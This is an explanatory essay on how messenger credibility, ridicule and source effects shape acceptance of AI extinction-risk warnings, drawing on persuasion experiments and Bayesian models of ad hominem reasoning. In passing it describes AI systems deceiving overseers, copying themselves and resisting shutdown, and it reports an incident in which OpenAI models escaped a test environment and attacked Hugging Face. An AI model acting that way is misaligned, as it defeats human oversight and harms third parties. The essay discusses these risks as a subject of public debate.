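# How messenger credibility and ridicule shape public acceptance of AI risk arguments

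## Who warns about AI, and what would it mean for the warnings to be accepted?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who take it seriously argue roughly that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at nearly every mental task, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system pursues the goals its builders intended. A system with other goals could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist a shutdown, and if it were capable enough, people might never regain control. Many people who warn about AI also fear that others will use it to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that the word "doom" covers both this misuse and the loss of control.

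In May 2023, many of the best-known scientists and executives in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Experts disagree widely about how likely this outcome is. A person's estimate of the probability is called their p(doom). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gives a p(doom) of 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero for Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern AI.

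### The people who warn

The oldest group to warn about AI formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He founded it to speed up AI development, but came to think the result could be a disaster and redirected the institute toward preventing one. He also created LessWrong, a website that became a center of the rationalist community, whose members, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, try to reason using probability theory and correct for their own biases. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of the split between AI safety and AI ethics research, traces the safety field back to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

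Outsiders found much about the rationalist community odd. Yudkowsky never attended college, and the science journalist John Horgan wrote, with some affection, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his essays "exude the arrogance of the autodidact". Many readers found him through a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Some rationalists live in communal houses and have several partners, and some former members describe parts of the community as cult-like. Ian Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, also cites abusive experiments and race science, and argues that this history matters now that the community's alumni are asking the public to trust them on AI.

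Effective altruists, who try to calculate how money and careers can do the most good, brought funding. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. The most influential were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Both also invested early in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Sam Bankman-Fried, another large donor to effective altruism, went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

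Suspicion of these funders comes from both right and left. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. ("Doomer" is a usually mocking label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe.) On the left, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres connect the movement's ideas to eugenics, a charge that *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, discusses. A milder worry is insularity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on reputation, and a small group with a lot of policy influence.

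Academic scientists are harder to dismiss. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Yann LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and has since won a Nobel Prize. Stuart Russell co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Critics of these three can point to LeCun, who runs an AI company and is not worried, or can object that knowing how to build neural networks does not make anyone an expert on extinction. Some suspect vanity. Marc Andreessen, writing in June 2023 for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, applied to AI's builders a remark John von Neumann made about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

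Warnings also come from the companies building AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of catastrophe, and so do many of his staff. Casey Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, calls AI companies "flawed messengers", open to charges of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture (bending rules to protect established firms). The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and treats the whole story of AI doom as one the industry has imposed on everyone else. Yet company staff also know the most. They work with new models weeks before the public sees them (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), so outsiders often cannot check their warnings.

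Police have arrested members of the protest group Stop AI for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Wennerberg (2026) writes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that these activists seem "a little bit mad" but obviously sincere, while the researchers who discuss extinction in calm, clinical prose do not sound as if they believe it. If other people react the same way, both manners make a warner less credible. Protesters are also blamed for violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a senior colleague of Altman's blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and The Philadelphia Inquirer found that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. An introduction to Zershaaneh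 Qureshi's June 2026 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun instead treats the attack as part of a populist anger at corporate elites that mostly takes the form of protests against data centers.

Politicians and clergy were late to join the warnings about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, and Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical. Neither Sanders nor the pope is an AI expert, and the pope deferred to people who are. He told reporters that people should take seriously the concerns of "many of the experts", according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy by his political opponents. Someone who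 trusts Trump could take a warning from Sanders as part of that political opposition.

### Strange, unqualified or self-interested

Critics often combine the complaints that a messenger is strange, is not an expert, and has something to gain. Andreessen's essay makes all three within a few paragraphs, calling the AI risk movement a "cult" and its position "non-scientific", and saying that its professionals "are paid to be doomers".

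The three complaints don't all apply to the same people. Yudkowsky is unconventional and has no degree, but he has no AI product to sell, although MIRI does depend on donors. Amodei has the expertise, but he runs a company worth $965 billion. Hinton is hard to fit under any of the three. Critics can also make different complaints about the same person. When Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives", some people called it a marketing ploy. The political scientist Ian Bremmer instead professed surprise at such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*), though Coxon had written of three years' research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because it would be strange for a company to choose an ignorant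 newcomer to do its marketing.

Each complaint also bears differently on whether to believe the warning. A speaker without expertise may be honestly mistaken, while one with something to gain has a reason to distort the truth. Evidence can help test that second suspicion. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, himself a leading rationalist blogger, answers the cynics by pointing out that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that Amodei's belief did not come from his business, though it leaves open whether the business now affects which remedies he favors. Strangeness is the weakest of the three reasons for doubt, since how people live has little to do with what a machine will do. Duncan would presumably reply that a community's record does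 show something about its judgment.

Two of the complaints concern what persuasion researchers call *source credibility*, which is how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. Because credibility is a matter of perception, a real expert can have less of it than a charlatan. Strangeness can lower credibility too, but it can also lead to ridicule and stigma. *Ridicule* means treating a claim or its holder as laughable instead of answering the claim. Wennerberg encountered something close to this at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, where the audience laughed at a question about why extinction campaigners and data-center protesters have so little to do with each other. *Stigma* is a mark that lowers a person's standing and can pass to those who associate with that person or repeat the idea. A legislative aide who privately finds the argument sound may keep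 quiet to avoid becoming a "doomer" too. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the extinction claim spent years mostly outside the range of "career-safe political speech".

### Four levels of acceptance

Accepting a warning can mean hearing it, believing it, ranking it as a priority, or supporting policy because of it. A voter might read that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. She has then heard the warning, but she may think it is nonsense. She may find it plausible and still vote on rent and hospital bills because those problems are more immediate. Or she may put AI at the top of her list and still oppose a pause in development because she thinks China would not join in.

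People get stuck at each of these points. The Dutch author Rutger Bregman writes in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026) that when he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger, he thought "what a waste of talent". He had heard the warning but did not believe it. Some experts believe the warning but don't treat it as a priority. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 42% agreed that AI that outperforms humans was too far away to be worth worrying about, so some respondents must have held both views. The wider public may have done something similar after the alarm of 2023. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) says "we moved on".

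People can support a policy without believing the warning behind it, so the levels of acceptance do not always build on one another. The signatories of one declaration of AI policy priorities included labor unions and a conservative think tank, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that such allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. They may care about jobs, electricity bills or corporate power. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of belief in extinction risk.

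The same messenger can also help a warning get attention while making people less likely to accept it. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had a video that performed poorly until he replaced the word "blackmail" in its title with "murder", after which it drew 10 million views. The change got the warning heard, but the view count does not measure how many viewers believed it or how many decided that people who talk this way are cranks.

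### What else could explain the doubt

It is unclear how much the image of the people who gave the warnings held back acceptance at each of these levels, because several rival explanations do not involve the messengers.

One explanation for the skepticism is that the evidence was weak. For years the argument rested on reasoning about systems that did not exist, and Andreessen's demand for a "testable hypothesis" was fair. As late as April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. If this explanation is right, many skeptics would have doubted the argument whoever made it.

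Another explanation is that nothing had visibly gone wrong. The doomers' case seemed to be in trouble when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, as Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newton notes that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022, and that "AI felt less serious then".

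Commercial interests influence the audiences and opponents of AI warnings as well as the people who give them. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump back political committees that attack the safety movement as "doomers", and investors, employees and satisfied users have reasons to hope the warnings are wrong. Party politics may also affect whether people accept the warnings, if they take their view of AI from the politicians they already follow.

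These explanations are hard to separate from an effect of the messenger because so much changed at once. By September 2026, when Coxon resigned, there had been serious incidents, a popular backlash against data centers and a run of warnings from inside the companies. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people said much the same as Coxon but reached far fewer people. That is evidence against the idea that credentials alone decide who gets a hearing, but it does not show whether the difference came from events, the public mood or the drama of a resignation. Researchers can get a cleaner answer by giving different groups the same text under different names. Any difference in how much the text persuades each group is then a *source effect*, a change in persuasion that comes from who delivers the message.

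## How much does it matter who delivers a message?

Two Yale psychologists, Hovland and Weiss (1951), ran the classic test of a source effect in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave students in a history course a booklet of four articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. They wrote each article so that either of two authors could plausibly have produced it, then varied the name at the end. Some students read that the submarine article was by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the atomic bomb, while others read the same text under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, about 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

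Hovland and Weiss's main analysis covers the 61 students who came to all three sessions. Under a trusted name, the articles moved opinion toward their conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases (students who moved toward it minus students who moved away). Under a distrusted name, the figure was 6.6%. The gap was widest for the article on submarines, at 36% under a trusted name and zero under a distrusted one. For an article on the future of movie theaters, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Students scored about the same on a factual quiz whichever name they saw, so a distrusted name did not stop them from learning what the article said.

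Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, without advance notice, and the difference had disappeared. Net agreement with the trusted sources had dropped to about 12%, while agreement with the distrusted ones had risen to about 14%.

This study was small, and its subjects were all Yale undergraduates. None of them read an unsigned article, so Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that they could not tell whether a trusted source had made an article more persuasive or a distrusted one had made it less so. That distinction matters for AI. The students were also a captive audience. Outside a classroom, people can skip an article because of who wrote it and never hear its argument.

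### The sleeper effect

Psychologists call a delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and other colleagues first noticed something like it during the Second World War, when an army film seemed to shift soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and Weiss proposed that readers store the arguments along with a reason to reject them, and that the link between the two gradually weakens in memory. Agreement can rise even if readers still remember the source, as long as they stop thinking of it whenever the topic comes up.

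Later researchers struggled to reproduce the sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In a long series of experiments, they found that it mostly appeared when people learned that the source lacked credibility after reading the message. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in a meta-analysis titled *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found that the arguments also have to be persuasive by themselves, and the reason for doubt has to be strong enough to suppress their effect at first. The sleeper effect is also larger when people are able and motivated to think about the message.

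People who have been given a reason to doubt a message agree with it slightly more over time, on average. Psychologists measure such changes with *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement rose by only 0.08 among people who had a reason to doubt the message, while it fell by 0.21 among people who had heard it from a credible source. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed mostly because trusted speakers lost their advantage.

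AI warnings mostly don't meet the condition about timing. People who read an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky usually know beforehand that he wrote it, and may have heard that he is a "doomer". Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when thinking of either the speaker or the position brings the other to mind, as is roughly true of Yudkowsky and extinction.

Reminders of who delivered a message matter too. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland asked people for their opinions a second time, right after reminding some of them who the speaker had been. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, calculate that the gap between credible and noncredible speakers was initially 0.35. Three weeks later it had shrunk to 0.02 among people who got no reminder and grown to 0.75 among those who did. Critics who attach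 the word "doomer" to each new warning may be giving people the same kind of reminder.

### When people rely on the source and when they weigh the argument

Source effects varied so much between studies that researchers began to ask when they occur. The most influential answer is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model*, which describes two routes to persuasion.

In the *elaboration likelihood model*, a person who is both motivated and able to think about a message takes the *central route*. She goes through the arguments, and her opinion reflects the balance of her thoughts for and against them. Opinions formed this way tend to last and to predict what people do. If she lacks the motivation or the ability, she takes the *peripheral route* and relies on a cue that is easy to process, such as the speaker's credentials. These opinions tend to fade sooner. Shelly Chaiken's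 *heuristic-systematic model* draws much the same distinction, and adds that people do only as much thinking as they need to feel reasonably confident.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each heard a recording arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. The psychologists varied three things:

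- Some students heard that the university might introduce the exam the following year, and others that it would come in ten years, long after they had left.
- Some heard that the recording was based on a report by a national commission under a Princeton professor, and others that a local high school class had written the report.
- Some heard strong arguments, with statistics and data, and others weak ones, such as the story of a friend who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

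The table shows the average attitude toward the exam in each group, on a standardized scale where higher means more favorable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Arguments | Next year, commission | Next year, school class | In ten years, commission | In ten years, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

For students who might have to sit the exam, argument quality made a difference of about 1.1 points and the source about 0.1. The source mattered more to students who would be gone by then, making a difference of about 0.7 points compared with 0.3 for argument quality. A weak case from the commission even did better with this group than a strong case from the school class, although that difference was not statistically significant.

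Other experiments found the same pattern. Chaiken (1980) found that a likable speaker persuaded people with little at stake, while a larger number of arguments persuaded people with a lot at stake. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found that sports celebrities in magazine ads had more influence on people with little interest in the product.

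A danger that seems distant and technical looks like a clear case for the peripheral route. Before 2023, most people who came across the argument that AI could cause human extinction had no pressing reason to work through it, and few could have checked its claims about how machines learn. They would have relied on easier questions, such as whether the speaker was a professor or whether other sensible people were worried.

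The comparison is imperfect because the exam in ten years could never affect the students, whereas a catastrophe in ten years would affect nearly everyone alive. But a reader has to find the warning at least slightly plausible before it feels personally relevant, and whether she does may depend on the source. Motivation also doesn't guarantee ability, since a frightened reader in 2026 may badly want to judge the argument for herself and still be unable to tell whether a company's safety tests are any good. By contrast, the two-route account predicts that a more respectable spokesman would do little to change the minds of specialists who think the argument is weak.

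The 1981 experiment also contains evidence that the message affects how people judge the messenger. The psychologists asked the students to rate how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. Attributing the message to the commission instead of the school class raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while using strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin argue on this basis that people may use the arguments to judge the speaker's expertise. In their own experiment, good arguments were persuasive partly because they made the speaker seem more expert. Similarly, a listener who finds the idea of human extinction absurd could conclude that anyone who believes it is a crank. A poll that found low trust in the messenger and low belief in the message would not show which had caused the other.

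### How large is the effect?

Kumkale and colleagues give the most useful estimate of the average effect of a source's credibility. They pooled 53 sets of results, covering about 4,500 people, from experiments that attributed the same message to a credible and a noncredible source and measured opinions at least twice. The average effect was 0.35 to 0.42 right after the message, depending on the statistical method, and 0.21 to 0.23 about two weeks later. An older, broader review by Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell (1993) found that expertise had a larger effect than a speaker's other characteristics.

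Suppose that half of an audience agrees with a message from a source it does not find credible. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 means that roughly 64% would agree if the source were credible. At the later figure of 0.21, roughly 58% would agree. That is enough to win a close vote, but many people would have reached the same opinion whoever was speaking.

The effect varied widely between audiences. Among people who had no opinion on the issue and knew little about it, the immediate effect was 0.75, which in the same example would raise agreement from 50% to about 77%. Within about two weeks it fell to 0.35. Among people who already had an opinion, the immediate effect was 0.33 for those who knew little and 0.24 for those who knew a lot. Kumkale and colleagues conclude that people rely on the source mainly when they have no better basis for judgment.

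If that holds for AI, the messenger probably mattered most when the public first heard the idea, and matters less now that many people have a view of their own. In that case, a bad first impression could also have faded, unless people repeatedly heard the argument together with the reason to dismiss it.

The effect may be smaller in real life than in these experiments. The experimenters often compared extremes, as with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, and the meta-analysis left out studies in which participants failed to notice that one source was less credible. The difference in credibility between an AI professor and an AI blogger is smaller. People also hear about AI from many speakers at once. On the other hand, participants in these studies had to read the message, so the results don't show any effect the source has on who pays attention. The studies also mostly measured whether people agreed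 with a message, which is only one of the four levels of acceptance, and none measured whether people gave an issue higher priority.

Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a speaker's high credibility could increase persuasion, reduce it or make no difference, depending on what the audience thought beforehand. They proposed that people who already lean toward a position think of more arguments for it when its advocate seems less credible. A speaker with low credibility may therefore do little harm among sympathizers, who may then underestimate the harm among everyone else.

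### Expertise, honesty and warmth

The high school class in the Missouri experiment lacked expertise, but nobody had reason to think the students were lying. The Yale students who distrusted *Pravda* on submarines presumably doubted its honesty rather than its expertise. Researchers on trust often split trustworthiness further into integrity (honesty and good principles) and benevolence (good intentions toward the audience). *Constructing and influencing perceived authenticity in science communication* traces this division to work on trust within organizations. *Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists* adds that people pay more attention to those they like and with whom they share an identity.

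People often rate experts higher on knowledge than on warmth or trustworthiness. Susan Fiske and Cydney Dupree (2014) asked Americans how people see various occupations, and scientists were rated competent but rather cold, like lawyers and chief executives. Fiske and Dupree argue that scientists therefore have the public's respect but not its full trust, because audiences also care about an expert's intentions. In the 2025 survey *They never appear on TV ...*, some people in South Africa and Germany suspected scientists in the public eye of pushing a government's agenda, and a few distrusted them because of their visibility. More credentials would do little to ease that suspicion, and more media appearances might make it worse.

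Speakers can win trust by arguing against their own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) showed people an interview about how much power the courts should have, given by either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. His expertise was the same in both cases, but when he argued for stronger courts, listeners could no longer explain his opinion by what he stood to gain.

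Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) worked out this reasoning in more detail, using a political speech about a company that was polluting a river. A listener may suspect that the speaker's background has given him a one-sided view of the facts, or that he knows better but is telling his audience what it wants to hear. A speaker who takes an unexpected position removes the suspicion, and listeners found such a speaker less biased and more persuasive. Economists would call a statement like this a *costly signal*, one that is more believable because the speaker gives something up by making it.

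An AI executive who warns about AI, or a researcher who gives up a job to do so, could also gain credibility by speaking against their own interest. But this depends on what the listener thinks the speaker's interests are. A listener who believes that Dario Amodei loses money by frightening his customers should find his warnings more convincing than a professor's, but one who sees the warnings as marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture won't think he is sacrificing anything. The experiments avoided this problem by using speakers whose interests were obvious, such as a criminal arguing for tougher courts.

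### Does it hurt to seem odd?

Strangeness is neither incompetence nor dishonesty, and experiments on it point in both directions.

Some studies find that people judge experts less favorably when they don't look as expected. Shakaib Rehman and colleagues (2005) showed clinic patients photographs of doctors. The patients preferred doctors in white coats and said they would trust them more than doctors in casual clothes. Ana Gheorghiu, Mitchell Callan and William Skylark (2017) had people rate the faces of real scientists. People were more interested in the work of scientists who looked competent, moral and attractive. When asked who was likely to be a good scientist, they again favored the competent and moral faces but rated the attractive ones lower. Viewers evidently used their idea of what a scientist looks like to judge research they knew nothing about.

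Other experiments found a benefit. Silvia Bellezza, Francesca Gino and Anat Keinan (2014) called it the "red sneakers effect", after the idea of a professional who wears them in a formal setting. Students gave higher status and competence to a professor at a top university who had a beard and wore a T-shirt than to one who was clean-shaven and wore a tie. The explanation is that breaking a norm can be a costly signal too, because only someone secure in their position can afford it. The benefit disappeared when observers thought the person had broken the norm by accident. (Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies, so this result needs independent confirmation more than most.)

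Wijnand van Tilburg and Eric Igou (2014) found a similar benefit for artists. People thought more highly of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* after reading that he had cut off part of his ear. The benefit was weaker for conventional art and for artists whose eccentricity seemed to be an act. People expect artists to be unusual, but few want that in a risk assessor.

The effect of a messenger's oddness seems to depend largely on their prior standing. *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (Aronson, 1966) found that a clumsy blunder made a highly able person more appealing and a mediocre one less so. The experiment measured liking, which is very different from belief in an alarming prediction, but its result agrees with the red sneakers study. An established professor can have odd habits without losing credibility, or even gain from them. Yudkowsky had no such standing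 when most people first heard of him, so listeners could easily take his oddness as more evidence that he was not a serious person.

The effect of a messenger's manner also depends on the audience. Bellezza and colleagues found that assistants in Milan's luxury boutiques took a shopper in gym clothes for a better customer than one in a fur coat, while women asked at the city's train station did not. The assistants knew that rich people sometimes dress badly. Technology investors in San Francisco, who have met many founders without degrees or formal clothes, may likewise read an eccentric manner as confidence, while a congressional aide or a newspaper editor may take the same person for a crank.

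## Is it reasonable to judge a warning by the person who gives it?

The experiments on source effects show that people take the speaker into account, but not whether they should. Few people would call a patient irrational for trusting her doctor over an anonymous blog, but books on critical thinking list the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks a person instead of answering the claim, as a fallacy. One way to tell the reasonable cases from the unreasonable ones is to treat the warning as evidence and ask how much weight it deserves.

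### What a warning is worth

A warning supports a claim to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the claim were true than if it were false. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the warning if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. According to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, the odds that the claim is true after hearing the warning are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

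Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. An ordinary source would warn her with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a warning raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The table shows the same calculation for other speakers, using made-up but plausible numbers.

| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
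|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary source | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Someone who would warn either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| A reluctant insider | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| Two ordinary sources who judge independently | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 64% |
| Two ordinary sources, one copying the other | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |

An insider is less likely than an ordinary source to speak up about a real danger, but his warning is stronger evidence because he would hardly ever give it without cause. A permanent alarmist may well be right, but he would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, so the listener learns nothing new from it.

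In practice listeners don't know how reliable a speaker is. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use a simple model, similar to one by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which reliability is a second unknown. The chance of hearing a warning is then an average over the two possibilities:

P(warning | danger) = P(warning | danger, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(warning | danger, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

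Suppose the listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the speaker always gets it right and a 40% chance that his warnings are no better than a coin toss. For the listener, the probability of a warning is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is not, the same as for the ordinary source.

However decisive the evidence the speaker claims to have, he can't raise this listener's confidence in his warning above 31%, because she always has to allow for the chance that he is unreliable.

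The warning also changes her opinion of him. If he warns her of a danger she thought had a 10% chance of being real, her estimate of the chance that he is reliable drops from 60% to 23%. If she had put the danger at 1%, that estimate would drop to 3%, and her belief in the danger would rise only to 4%. So a listener who finds extinction from AI far-fetched commits no fallacy by deciding that the person predicting it is probably a crank. But a second, independent warning also helps the first speaker. In the 10% case, it brings the probability that he is reliable back up to 48%. To the extent that Geoffrey Hinton reached his conclusion independently, his public warning in 2023 was a reason to think better of Eliezer Yudkowsky too.

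### Fair and unfair attacks on the person

Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, argues that some attacks on the person are legitimate and others are not. In Bayesian terms, an attack is fair if it gives the listener a reason to change the likelihood ratio.

A messenger's bias can clearly be a reason to discount a warning. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company-funded report that doesn't criticize the drug therefore gives a doctor very little evidence about it. The same reasoning applies to the charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing. If a company would issue them whether or not its models were dangerous, they are no evidence of danger. Reassurance from an investor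 who would offer it either way is likewise no evidence of safety.

It's also fair to doubt a warning from someone who depends on other people's opinions or has a history of false alarms. Dress, hobbies and social circle matter only if they bear on reliability. Writing Harry Potter fan fiction, for example, doesn't seem to make someone more likely to raise a false alarm about computers. Living in a house where everybody believes in AI doom is relevant, because pressure to agree may shape the housemates' views regardless of the evidence. That pressure can be just as strong in an office full of conventional people.

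A listener who knows nothing else about a speaker isn't foolish to treat oddness as a weak sign of poor judgment if most of the strange people she has met with grand theories were wrong. But she should stop relying on oddness once she has better evidence, such as the speaker's arguments or past predictions.

Even a fair attack on a speaker's credibility does less to disprove a danger than critics tend to think. If a listener thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real before she heard the warning, showing that the speaker would have given it whether or not the danger was real returns her to 10%, not to zero. The warning counts as evidence against the danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is unreal, as a habitual liar might be, and few critics of AI safety researchers accuse them of that.

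### Do people reason this way?

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and argument roughly as the model predicts. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues. In one, a speaker told someone that a new drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker had read about either one experiment or fifty, in either the journal *Science* or a junk email. Students rated how convinced the listener should be. The source affected ratings more than the number of experiments did, but both mattered, and strong evidence from a good source was rated especially convincing. This fits the model, in which the effects of source and evidence multiply.

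In a second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates reported their own belief that an energy drink worked, before and after reading a message from either a consumer watchdog or the same junk email. The source made a significant difference only when the message's argument was middling, citing endorsements from sports teams and players. It made no significant difference when the message cited scientific tests or offered little except enthusiasm about the bubbles. This is a lenient test of the Bayesian theory, which allows the source's effect to grow or shrink as the argument gets stronger, depending on how convinced people already are.

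In *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) tested the argument that something must be bad because Hitler favored it. The strength of this argument should depend on how much more likely Hitler was to favor bad things than good ones. In two experiments they asked people to estimate these probabilities, and in a third they supplied the frequencies. They then calculated how convincing the argument should be, without adjusting the model to fit the answers, and people's ratings matched the calculations well. Someone who dismisses AI risk because Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted fraudster, gave money to effective altruism is making the same type of argument. It is weak because a fraudster also has good reason to back respectable causes.

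People seem to learn from groups in a similar way. In three online experiments with 886 Americans, Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths found in *Learning From Aggregated Opinion* that a Bayesian model predicted people's judgments better than two rival models. Few people have strong feelings about energy drinks, though, so these findings don't guarantee that people reason as well about a subject that frightens or politically divides them.

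### Choosing between experts

Someone who hears Hinton warn about AI and Yann LeCun offer reassurance faces what Goldman calls the novice/two-expert problem. She doesn't trust any opinions she has about AI enough to judge either man by them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could still use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other third-party appraisals, signs of bias, and track records.

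Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award, so credentials don't help much in choosing between them. Judged by their interests, Hinton seems more credible, because he left Google while LeCun runs an AI company. But Goldman warns that a whole research community can share a bias, for example by exaggerating its findings to win funding. Critics could suspect AI safety research of such a bias because it has relied on a few rich donors, and safety researchers could suspect the far larger AI industry of one too.

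Arguments are hard for a layperson to judge because so many of the claims in them are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that she can't check them. She can still notice in a debate whether one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign that the first side has more expertise. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, which a skilled debater can produce without knowing more.

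Counting heads is risky. When a second expert agrees with the first, the likelihood ratio grows by a factor of

P(second agrees | first warns, danger) ÷ P(second agrees | first warns, no danger)

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether or not the danger is real, so the follower's agreement multiplies the odds of danger by 1, and a guru with a thousand such followers counts as one person. Someone who adopts the guru's view 40% of the time, regardless of whether it is true, also adds no evidence. Agreement from someone who checks the guru's reasoning and might reject it is evidence. If she would agree with probability 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.5 when it is not, her agreement raises the listener's belief from 31% to 42%.

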